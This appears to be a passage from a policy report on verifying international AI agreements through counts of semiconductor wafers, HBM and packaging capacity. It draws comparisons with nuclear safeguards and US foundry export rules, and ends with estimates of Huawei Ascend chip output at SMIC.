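*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that design disclosures may harm companies less than they expect, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip technology. This argument is unlikely to persuade a designer whose latest chip is still secret. It seems more promising to show inspectors less, starting with only the die size, the process and a coarse image.

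Opening the tracking system to inspectors is arguably a bigger concession than showing them a die, because a rival foundry could learn a lot from a year of yields and machine settings. Inspectors could ask for only the fields they need, such as the wafer code, product code, process and step number, and leave out the settings. They would then have fewer entries to cross-check, so a false record would be more likely to go undetected.

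### The US foundry due diligence rule

An American export rule is the closest thing to a working system for checking designs and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says the rule is meant to protect national security and help foundries and packaging companies comply with controls on advanced chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, the rule imposes a broader licence requirement on companies that create circuits on wafers and companies that package and test chips for others.

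The rule starts with the process node. Any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or a more advanced node needs someone reliable to vouch for its performance, whatever the chip is for. Otherwise, the authorities presume that it is a controlled AI chip and the exporter needs a licence. CSIS points out that an exporter could lose a sale of a chip well below the performance limit because nobody acceptable will vouch for it.

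One way to overcome the presumption is for the chip to come from an approved or "authorized" designer. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a government committee approves designers after considering their record on export controls, their ability to prevent misuse of computing resources and their relationships with other companies. Until a deadline, a designer can also count as authorized without full approval, but it must be in Taiwan or a country closely allied with the United States and can't have its headquarters in China, so Sophgo wouldn't have qualified. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes how authorized designers give information to the foundry, which passes it to the government.

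The alternative is a transistor count. A foundry or approved packaging company that packages the chip can confirm that it has too few transistors to be of concern. CSIS puts the limit at around 30 to 40 billion, depending on whether the chip contains HBM and on the year of export. The company can estimate the number from the die's area and process, without understanding the design. For example, an H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm². At that density, 30 billion would take up about 305 mm² and 40 billion about 407 mm².

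An unpackaged die can pass the test even if the finished chip would fail it. If a designer split the H100 into four equal dies, each would have about 20 billion transistors, and only the packager would see all 80 billion together. This is a good reason to include packagers in any check that starts with wafers.

The rule's temporary route for designers was due to narrow on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would need to have applied for approval and would keep its authorised status for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026.

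There was also doubt about whether the rule still fully applied. In May 2025 the government said it wouldn't enforce a related rule on the worldwide export of AI chips. In his letter for the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar wrote that this left it unclear whether a foundry could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the extra checks. He urged the government to state that the foundry rule remained in effect. The extension of the designer deadline in April 2026 suggests that the government still considered at least that part of the rule in force.

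Treaty inspectors could borrow the presumption and treat every wafer on an advanced process as an AI wafer until someone showed otherwise. Companies that want an exemption would then have to disclose the evidence for it, so inspectors would not need to prove that a wafer carries AI chips.

The rest of the rule suits a treaty less well because it relies on foundries to collect and report the information and to check what designers and packagers have claimed. Nobody in this system inspects randomly chosen wafers. CSIS doubts that the government has the capacity to enforce such complex rules, even when foundries want to comply.

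### Proposals for monitoring fabs and design tools

Baker's scheme relies less on honest reporting by the fab. It covers three ways for a state to make AI chips in secret. A fab with declared machines could make more chips than it reports, which the instruments, purchase records and exit monitoring mentioned earlier are meant to detect. A declared fab could contain undeclared machines, so inspectors would search for them, check the building for hidden rooms and watch for machine parts coming in. Or the state could build a secret fab, so inspectors would look for one using satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious sites.

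Baker finds at least five layers of defence against large numbers of AI chips reaching undeclared locations, including later checks on where the chips go. He tentatively considers the system highly reliable, but presents it to show that reliable verification is possible, not to recommend it.

The scheme is stronger on hidden production than on mislabelled production. Exit monitoring, for example, comes from arms treaties under which American and Soviet monitors lived beside a few of each other's missile plants and checked every object large enough to contain a banned missile. They could use tape measures, scales and, if necessary, an X-ray scanner. Wafers leave a fab in standard carriers, and a carrier of AI wafers has the same shape as a carrier of phone wafers. Monitors would have to open it and recognise the chips. (The later New START treaty dropped permanent exit monitoring, reportedly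 because it was expensive and not very useful.)

Baker leaves open which chips would count as AI chips. His estimate that inspections would cost roughly what states accept for nuclear safeguards assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's production without interrupting it. He warns that costs could otherwise be much higher, which favours using instruments and sampling finished wafers over stopping the line.

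In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests two ways to bring in design information earlier. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which supply leading chip design software, could restrict their tools to legitimate users doing permitted work. Besides this software, designers need a kit of files from the foundry with the rules for its process. Scher also suggests working with foundries, which can see much of the designs they print, and using teardowns to check the performance of finished chips.

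Scher wants to prevent research into better AI chips rather than count existing ones. A fab could print a secret batch of an approved design without anyone opening the design software. But inspectors could compare the list of designers who received the foundry's kit with the mask register. If a designer had received a kit for a 3 nm process and finished designing a large processor, but no matching mask set appeared on the register, inspectors would have a reason to ask what happened to the design.

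### What nuclear accounting relied on besides the balance

A wafer account needs so much other information to support it, but this does not invalidate the comparison with nuclear accounting, which has never been used alone either. Nuclear inspectors also check the plant's design, put seals and cameras on material between visits, and look for undeclared plants.

Nuclear inspectors call the first of these design information verification. States submit details such as floor plans, and inspectors compare them with the building during construction and afterwards. They use simple measuring tools, satellite images and sometimes equipment that can detect hidden underground rooms. A fab could accept the same kind of check, but the check concerns the design of the factory and gives no precedent for reading the design of its products.

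Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an old measurement. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody opened the store, the amount inside hasn't changed. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in use, according to figures that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes. Seals would be little use on wafers in production, which move between machines constantly, but they would suit masks better. Inspectors could keep AI mask sets in a sealed cabinet when the fab wasn't meant to be using them, and a camera could record when workers took them out. The fab could again get around this by using a duplicate set.

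Checks for undeclared plants came later. In the early 1990s, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities while under an agreement designed mainly to verify declared ones. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report on more buildings and activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice.

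They can also ask to visit almost anywhere else in the country, but there they take environmental samples first and can use other methods if the samples don't settle the question. If a state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA another way. More than half of the non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had accepted the protocol when Baker wrote in 2023. The IAEA doesn't claim that the states without it have no undeclared facilities.

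Even with these powers, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with information from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. A chip agreement would probably depend on intelligence agencies too, although a secret advanced fab would have to obtain lithography machines from very few suppliers.

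This history shows that a balance can be useful even if it needs supporting evidence. It is also a good guide to finding secret fabs and protecting a count between visits, but it doesn't supply the missing measurement. The Additional Protocol makes little difference to routine inspections at declared plants, where inspectors already have gamma and neutron detectors that can identify nuclear material cheaply and without revealing much else. For a wafer, the equivalent is an image of the circuit, which is slower to obtain and may contain the owner's most valuable secret.

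The nuclear system is a reasonable model for combining a count with other evidence, but the job would be harder at a fab. Timing is also a worry, because inspectors had worked under the earlier agreements for about two decades before Iraq's programme exposed the gap. Baker recommends building a limited system for AI early, with flexible legal powers, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they are willing to. For wafers, that could mean agreeing now on what inspectors may photograph and testing those rules at a volunteer fab.

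## Using wafer counts to limit possible chip output

Inspectors can use wafer counts to calculate the most AI chips a country could have made, because every leading AI processor takes up space on an advanced wafer. They can do this even if governments never agree on what inspectors may photograph, and inspectors therefore learn nothing about any fab's designs or customers. This is the best argument for counting wafers, though the calculation would rule out a large secret output in some countries and almost nothing in others.

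### The upper bound

The calculation needs five numbers:

maximum computing power = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × computing power per chip

Inspectors count the wafers and can base the other numbers (dies per wafer, yield and performance per chip) on the best chip the country is likely to be able to make. For a chip like Nvidia's B200, the dies-per-wafer formula used earlier gives 64 dies. At a 60 per cent yield, about 38 work, which is enough for 19 two-die chips. Each chip has about 2.3 times the performance of an H100, so a wafer can supply about 44 H100-equivalents.

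Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components uses nearly the same formula in reverse, to estimate how many wafers went into a given number of chips. An upper bound on chip output can leave out the packaging losses that Epoch AI includes, because they only reduce output, usually by a few per cent.

Take two invented countries, Alder and Birch. Each declares that it made AI chips on 50,000 wafers last year. Alder has little other advanced production. Birch has a huge phone industry and finishes 100,000 advanced wafers a month. (For scale, the research firm TrendForce reports that TSMC was starting 150,000 3 nm wafers a month in the first half of 2026, with 180,000 expected by early in the fourth quarter.)

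| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a year | 60,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Declared AI wafers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Declared AI output, in H100-equivalents | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Upper bound, in H100-equivalents | 2.6 million | 53 million |
| Largest possible undeclared output | 0.4 million | 51 million |
| Upper bound divided by declared output | 1.2 | 24 |

From the wafer count and these assumptions alone, inspectors can say that Alder made at most 20 per cent more than it declared, but only that Birch made at most 24 times what it declared.

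Even Alder's 0.4 million is four times the threshold of 100,000 secret chips used earlier, so inspectors would want to check some of its phone wafers too. How many they need to check depends on the wafer count. Making 100,000 H100-equivalents in secret would take about 2,300 wafers. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would need to examine about 9 of Alder's other 10,000 wafers, but about 1,150 of Birch's 1.15 million.

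### How many advanced wafers go to AI

The world as a whole has recently looked more like Birch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, personal computers, networking equipment and other products. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

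Other Epoch AI figures for 2025 range from about 10 to 12 per cent, partly because they assume different delays between making a wafer and selling its chips. The true share for AI is somewhat higher, since the estimates leave out designers such as Huawei, Meta and Microsoft. Still, if every advanced wafer had carried AI processors, the world could have made roughly nine times as many as it did.

Epoch AI estimates wafer totals from TSMC's revenue, not from inspections. It divides the revenue from each process node by an estimated price per wafer, then divides the result by TSMC's share of world capacity to get a worldwide total. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90 per cent of the capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis put TSMC's shipments that quarter at 385,000, and the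 two estimates differed by between 6 and 13 per cent in the other three quarters of the year.

That agreement is impressive for outsiders, but not good enough for a treaty. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm, so a 10 per cent error would be 380,000 wafers, roughly the number the four AI designers used that year. An inspected count would remove nearly all of this error.

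*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimates that AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output will rise from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI systems as well as the AI processors, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. At an 86 per cent share, though, the upper bound would be only about 1.2 times actual AI production, as in Alder.

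The upper bound would stay loose at 2 nm, because some phone makers are moving to that node. An inspector who counted only 3 nm wafers in 2027 might be reassured even though a 2 nm fab filling phone orders could make a great many AI chips instead. The count has to include every node at which a fab could make AI chips.

Companies already consider moving wafers from phones to AI for commercial reasons. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC reallocated a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. That is six or seven per wafer, far fewer than the 19 two-die chips in the example above. One likely reason is that Rubin systems also need 3 nm wafers for their other processors and network switches. A cheat might make only the AI processors and get the other chips elsewhere, so inspectors should keep the higher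 figure.

The 700,000 extra processors would also need memory and packaging, and both were in short supply.

### Memory and packaging as further limits

Most leading AI chips use a packaging method from TSMC called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. It places the processor dies and HBM stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Phones don't need CoWoS or use HBM. According to Epoch AI, the four AI designers used about 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity and 90 per cent of the HBM supply in 2025.

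A country can't make more AI chips of this kind than its scarcest input allows, so inspectors can calculate a limit for each input and use the lowest. Suppose each of Birch's AI chips needs eight HBM stacks, and one packaging wafer holds 15 chips. Inspectors at the packaging plants and memory makers confirm the supplies below.

| Input | Birch's supply in a year | Chips it could support |
|---|---|---|
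| Advanced wafers | 1.2 million | 23 million |
| Packaging wafers | 70,000 | 1.05 million |
| HBM stacks | 8 million | 1 million |

Birch declared 960,000 chips, so it can have made at most 40,000 more, or about 92,000 H100-equivalents. This limit, which was reached without inspecting any phone chips, is far below the 51 million allowed by the wafer count alone.

The scarcest input changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 to 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity around the end of 2024. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and by the end of 2025 memory was scarcer, with the four using 97 per cent of the world's HBM. Chiam and colleagues regard 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints in 2026. A verifier would therefore be unwise to count memory or packaging instead of wafers.

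Some evidence suggests that an HBM count can reveal undeclared activity. Epoch AI subtracts the HBM that the four designers used from its estimate of world supply. This left 36 per cent, worth about $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024 and 15 per cent in the next quarter. US controls on HBM exports to China took effect in December 2024, and Chinese companies reportedly stocked up beforehand. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month. Epoch AI's remainder is quite similar to material unaccounted for (MUF), although it comes from financial estimates instead of measurements.

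The same subtraction for advanced wafers would probably have shown nothing unusual. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the remainder there includes the wafers that companies such as Apple and Qualcomm use, so even a large secret AI order could go unnoticed.

The Samsung shipments also show why inspectors would have to count stockpiles as well as deliveries. A country with millions of HBM stacks in a warehouse could make more chips than this year's deliveries would allow. Dies can be stored too. Because the fab finishes a processor wafer some weeks before the chip goes on sale, wafer and chip counts for a single month may not match. Annual totals are more reliable, as Epoch AI found with its own data.

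A chip designer could avoid some of these limits by having chips packaged outside TSMC. Chiam and colleagues mention a rival to CoWoS from Intel, and companies such as ASE and Amkor can do CoWoS-type work. Inspectors would need to count capacity at all these companies.

Designers can avoid HBM, but they lose more performance by doing so. They can use ordinary memory, which is slower, or put memory on the processor die itself, as Groq did in its early AI chips. The wafer limit would still apply to such chips, but an HBM limit would not.

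A country that makes its own memory could also switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area for the same amount of data, according to Chiam and colleagues, so a switched line would produce only about a third as much memory. An inspector who counts only declared HBM could miss this production, which is the same problem that phone wafers pose.

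### Subtracting the chips with known owners

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten instead use production figures to put an upper limit on the number of existing AI chips that somebody could be hiding. They start with Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

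Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million as well. That would leave "on the order of a million" chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A cautious verifier might prefer the figure of 4.5 million, which comes from a subtraction, because reducing it to about a million requires judgement. A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the chips, or 3 million.

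This method could also fail against a government that cheats, because Epoch AI's production estimates rely heavily on what companies earned from selling chips. If a fab made chips secretly and never sold them openly, the 20.2 million wouldn't include them. A wafer count would include the silicon they were made from, so it is a better starting point for new production.

A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team guesses in a post that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. This is lower than the figure of a million but consistent with it, because it describes what would remain after governments had put the institute's draft agreement on superintelligence into effect and searched for existing chips. The team member expects verifiers to catch effectively all newly made chips, and hidden ones should become fewer as they wear out.

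### Enrichment capacity as a closer parallel

The nuclear counterpart of this upper bound is the estimate of how much weapons material a country could produce with its enrichment plants, not the material balance. Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which describe the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes. If they know how many centrifuges a country has and how much separative work each does in a year, they can calculate its maximum output without knowing what it has declared.

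A Washington Institute analysis of Iran's programme shows how loose this limit becomes when the civilian industry is large. It estimates that making a batch of reactor fuel from 210 tons of natural uranium takes 120,000 separative work units. The highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000. A plant that could make the fuel in a year could therefore make enough material for 24 bombs instead. Birch's upper bound is also 24 times its declared AI output.

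The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made the limit tight by restricting capacity. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, an old type. American officials put each one's output at 0.9 to 1 SWU a year, or roughly 4,600 to 5,100 SWU in total, about enough to produce the material for one bomb. Iran also had to keep its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent below 300 kg, because starting from partly enriched uranium would have saved much of the work. Together, the two limits kept Iran more than a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Stored HBM and half-finished AI wafers would need a limit similar to the one on Iran's uranium stock.

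Iran claimed that an IR-1 performed only 0.66 SWU a year. At that rate, the same centrifuges would have needed about a year and a half. Both sides could agree on the number of centrifuges and still disagree about how much those centrifuges could produce, and the country under inspection gave the lower figure. A fab that wanted a more generous allowance would have the same reason to understate its yield.

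Without inspectors in North Korea, outside experts have to estimate the capacity of its enrichment plants. In June 2026 the country's leader visited a new plant, and state media released photographs. One expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) estimated that the plant held some 4,600 centrifuges in 28 groups, or cascades. Shin, in *Analysis of New DPRK Enrichment Facility*, also found 28 cascades but estimated about 9,184 centrifuges. Shin estimated that the plant could produce around 160 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, while another expert cited by 38 North gave a range of 100 to 200 kg.

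Shin did the analysis for VERTIC, a British organisation that studies how to verify treaties. For North Korea as a whole, Shin estimated 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kg, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who saw an enrichment plant there in 2010, had estimated 175 kg in 38 North's *Estimating North Korea’s Nuclear Stockpiles* (2021). He warned that all such estimates were highly uncertain and said the best remedy was to get inspectors back in.

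Even a partial view inside an enrichment plant helps in estimating its output. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* gives its 2023 estimate of the uranium North Korea could have made as 280 kg to 2.1 tonnes, a more than sevenfold range. After studying photographs of the enrichment halls, VERTIC put the maximum at 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. The cascades in the photographs looked suited to making reactor fuel, but VERTIC notes that this doesn't rule out weapons material, because other cascades may be out of view and operators can run uranium through the same cascades again.

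An inspected wafer count should be considerably better than these estimates because inspectors would know how many wafers there were. They would still have to estimate how many chips each wafer could supply, much as analysts estimate the work done by each centrifuge.

### How the assumptions change the bound

Alder's bound of 2.6 million relies on its own description of its process and yield. If inspectors don't believe Alder, they have to assume better figures, and the bound goes up:

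| What inspectors assume | Upper bound for Alder, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 5 nm process, 60 per cent yield | 2.6 million |
| 5 nm process, 85 per cent yield | 3.8 million |
| 5 nm process, every die works | 4.4 million |
| 3 nm process, every die works | 6.0 million |

The 85 per cent figure is the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for advanced nodes. The last row uses the earlier estimate that a 3 nm wafer holds about 1.35 times as much circuitry as a 5 nm wafer. That row gives the safest of the four limits, but it is 2.7 times what Alder declared, so the bound is no longer very tight.

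Inspectors could lower the bound again by verifying the manufacturing process, which is easier than verifying the yield. An inspector can compare the machines in the building with those a 3 nm process requires, or have a laboratory measure the transistors on a few dies. Verifying the yield requires the checks on rejected dies described earlier. Until those are in place, it seems best to assume that every die works and accept a looser bound.

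Nobody can check a secret chip design this way. The calculation uses a B200 because it is a known product, but a country with a better design could get more computing power from each wafer. The technical body that updates the wafer threshold would have to update this figure too.

All these numbers also depend on inspectors knowing about every fab. A secret plant making just 1,000 advanced wafers a month could add about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is a fifth of Alder's 2.6 million but only 1 per cent of Birch's 53 million, so undeclared fabs weaken the bound most where it would otherwise be most informative. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because such plants are too large and complex. They expect this to change if dangerous AI eventually needs much less computing power.

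### Which rules a wafer count can support

Whether a bound is tight enough depends on the rule that inspectors have to enforce.

| Rule | What a wafer count contributes | What else inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Halt all advanced production | Nearly everything; starts should be zero | A search for secret fabs; control of unfinished wafers |
| Cap advanced wafer capacity | Nearly everything; it measures the capped quantity | Proof of the process node |
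| Cap AI chips or their computing power | Enough if the upper bound is below the cap | Otherwise HBM and packaging counts, or design checks |
| Register every AI chip | A total to compare with the register | Yield, design and tracking after the fab |
| Ban certain customers | Very little | Checks on buyers and on where chips end up |

Article VI of the draft agreement in Aaron Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines several of these rules. It requires a technical body to monitor the production of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then testing, packaging and assembly, and to track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. If monitoring a plant isn't feasible, the plant must stop making AI chips until the technical body approves the monitoring arrangements.

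That is a weaker halt than the one in the table, because the plant could keep making phone chips. If it did, thousands of wafers would still move through a building that inspectors had already judged too hard to monitor. Stopping all advanced production there would be simpler. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm a shutdown, which would give inspectors a check independent of the fab's records.

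Any halt also needs a rule about unfinished wafers. With three months of production in progress, Alder would have about 12,500 AI wafers in its fabs on the day of the halt. If it could finish them, it would gain about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

The notes to Article VI consider a ban on making new AI chips, in case monitoring them proves impossible. They state that inspectors would still have to confirm that each plant was making only other chips or had closed. In Birch, inspectors would have to show that none of 1.2 million wafers carries an AI processor, so they would need a way to tell AI chips from other chips even under a ban.

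Article VI ends the monitoring requirement once the technical body has satisfactorily overseen a plant's closure or conversion. This makes sense if the owner removes the advanced lithography machines. But a fab that only switches from AI chips to phone chips can switch back with a new mask set, so its wafers should count toward the upper bound for as long as it can run an advanced process. The draft leaves the details to an annex, which would have to define a satisfactory conversion.

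A wafer count is best suited to verifying a cap on wafer capacity. Scher and Thiergart already want inspectors to check that fabs have the capacity they claim. But such a cap would harm other industries. To bring Birch's safest upper bound down to Alder's 6 million, its fabs would have to give up 95 per cent of their advanced wafers. Iran accepted a comparable limit, since 5,000 SWU a year is only about 4 per cent of the work needed for that batch of reactor fuel. It is hard to imagine a major chip producer accepting such a limit on its phone industry. A cap on HBM and advanced packaging would do far less harm, because so little of either is used for anything except AI.

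Article VI instead lets the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips countries make each year. The limits would allow for replacing old chips and modest growth, while preventing a stockpile that would help a country build superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement. If the limit were 6 million H100-equivalents for each country, the wafer count alone would show that Alder was within the limit, even on the least favourable assumptions in the table, but showing this for Birch would require the additional counts. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include a cap on chip production, while six include tracking it.

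Inspectors can check a register of every chip against the total implied by the wafer count, which the operator can't easily reduce. If Alder used 50,000 wafers for AI chips, a 60 per cent yield would give about 960,000 chips, and inspectors would need an explanation for a register of only 800,000. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because each percentage point of yield changes the total by 16,000 chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post suggests counting components at several stages of production and checking that defective parts are sent for disposal. The draft agreement would treat broken or defective AI chips as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. Applying that rule to rejected dies would remove much of the benefit of lying about yield.

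Article VI relies on transfer controls to enforce a ban on certain customers. Every sale of an AI chip would need authorisation, and the technical body would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. A wafer count could show that a fab had made more chips than it reported selling, but TSMC couldn't have used one to learn that Sophgo's chips were going to Huawei.

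## Checking wafer-based limits against estimates of Chinese AI chip output

Outside analysts have tried this calculation for China without inspectors or verified counts. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes processor dies for them on its 7 nm-class processes. Huawei usually keeps its production secret, so American officials, research institutes and banks have to estimate it. These estimates can affect policy. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a press report that the US considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

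### From 50,000 wafers to Ascend chips

The public estimate that shows the most working is in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025. Its subject is the Ascend 910C, which combines two of the dies that Huawei also sells singly as the 910B. Each die has an area of 665.61 mm². SMIC was then making about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month and expected to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. If it used all 50,000 for the 910C, the monthly output would be:

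| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 50,000 × 80 | 4 million |
| Fully working dies | × 20 per cent | 800,000 |
| Pairs of working dies | ÷ 2 | 400,000 |
| Chips that survive packaging | × 75 per cent | 300,000 |

The formula used earlier also gives 80 dies per wafer. CSIS attributes the yield and packaging figures to unnamed industry sources. Over a year, the total would be 3.6 million chips, or six per wafer. Counting the 800,000 working dies produced monthly as finished chips would overstate output by a factor of 2.7.

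CSIS didn't expect SMIC to make that many. Huawei also needs 7 nm wafers for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. The figure is a limit on what 50,000 wafers could yield under these assumptions, much like the upper bounds in the previous section.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change to the estimate | 910Cs a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 million |
| 20,000 wafers a month instead of 50,000 | 1.4 million |
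| 40 per cent die yield instead of 20 | 7.2 million |
| 90 per cent of packages survive instead of 75 | 4.3 million |
| 10 per cent of wafers carry Ascend dies instead of all | 0.36 million |

The share of SMIC's wafers used for AI chips matters most, and outsiders know little about it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, described it as a "relatively low percentage" because small phone chips made better business sense on a process with poor yields. They also thought the share could change quickly. Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi still get their processors from TSMC, so SMIC could stop making phone chips without leaving the country short of phones. An inspector therefore couldn't rely on China's demand for phones to keep SMIC's wafers in phone production.

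Yield is also uncertain. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's AI chip yield had reached about 40 per cent, but CSIS's sources said it was 20 per cent. The higher figure may include dies that work at reduced performance, for which Huawei's customers have little demand.

SMIC's phone chips provide a rough check on the 910B yield. Epoch AI gives the area of one Huawei phone processor as 137 mm² and uses a 70 per cent yield as an illustration. In the simple defect model described earlier, a 70 per cent yield on that chip implies about 18 per cent on the larger 910B die. A 40 per cent yield on the 910B would require about 83 per cent on the phone chip, well above the 50 to 70 per cent that CSIS reports. This favours the lower 910B figure, though the phone yields are also outside estimates and an AI chip can tolerate more defects.

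A new design can change the result even more than a better yield. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main new AI chip for 2026, has two dies of only about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer. At the defect density that gives a 20 per cent yield on the old die, about 38 per cent of the new dies would work. The 50,000 wafers a month would then supply 12.2 million chips a year, or about 20 per wafer. SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, so the real yield could be lower.

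Moving from the 910C to the 950 increases the computing power per wafer by less than the number of chips per wafer, because each 950 is less powerful. On paper, a 910C has about 0.8 times the performance of an H100 and a 950 about 0.5 times. A wafer's output still doubles, from roughly 5 H100-equivalents to 10, so a wafer threshold based on the 910C would be twice as high as it should be for the 950.

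### What the analysts estimated

Few of the other public estimates include enough detail to recalculate them. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) relays a forecast by an analyst at the bank Mizuho. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) covers congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. The National (2025) reports his figure alongside a much higher estimate of SMIC's capacity from the investment bank Jefferies.

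Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* is a Bloomberg report sourced to people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations built a median case and a deliberately high one in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites researchers who expected Chinese fabs to make fewer than half as many high-end chips as the nearly one million H200s China might buy.

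| Estimate | Date | Advanced wafers a month | Share for Ascend | Die yield | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Early 2025 | 50,000 by end of 2025 | All, hypothetically | 20% | 3.6 million a year |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | May 2025 | Not given | Not given | About 30% | 700,000 in 2025 |
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 200,000 in 2025 |
| Jefferies, in The National | June 2025 | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
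| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 by end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026 | At most 20,000 wafers | Lower than TSMC's | 805,000 in 2025; 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026 with Chinese HBM |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | About 300,000 910Cs in 2025; 700,000 chips in 2026 |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 400,000 to 800,000 in 2025; 1 to 2 million in 2026 |
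| Tang and Tran | February 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Under 500,000 comparable to the H200 in 2026, from all Chinese fabs |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Not used for the total | Not used | Not used | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 |

The estimates for the 910B and 910C all concern the same 665 mm² die, but some count dies and others count finished chips. Bloomberg's sources expected up to 1 million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026, including dies already in stock. The 2026 figure matches the number needed for 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a planned four-die chip. For 2025, 300,000 910Cs account for only 600,000 dies. The rest may have gone into the single-die 910B or stayed in stock.

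People also make mistakes when repeating the figures. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month, but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones. They presumably meant millions a year. McGuire gives SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which looks more like the SemiAnalysis article's forecast for 2026.

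### Dies that SMIC never made

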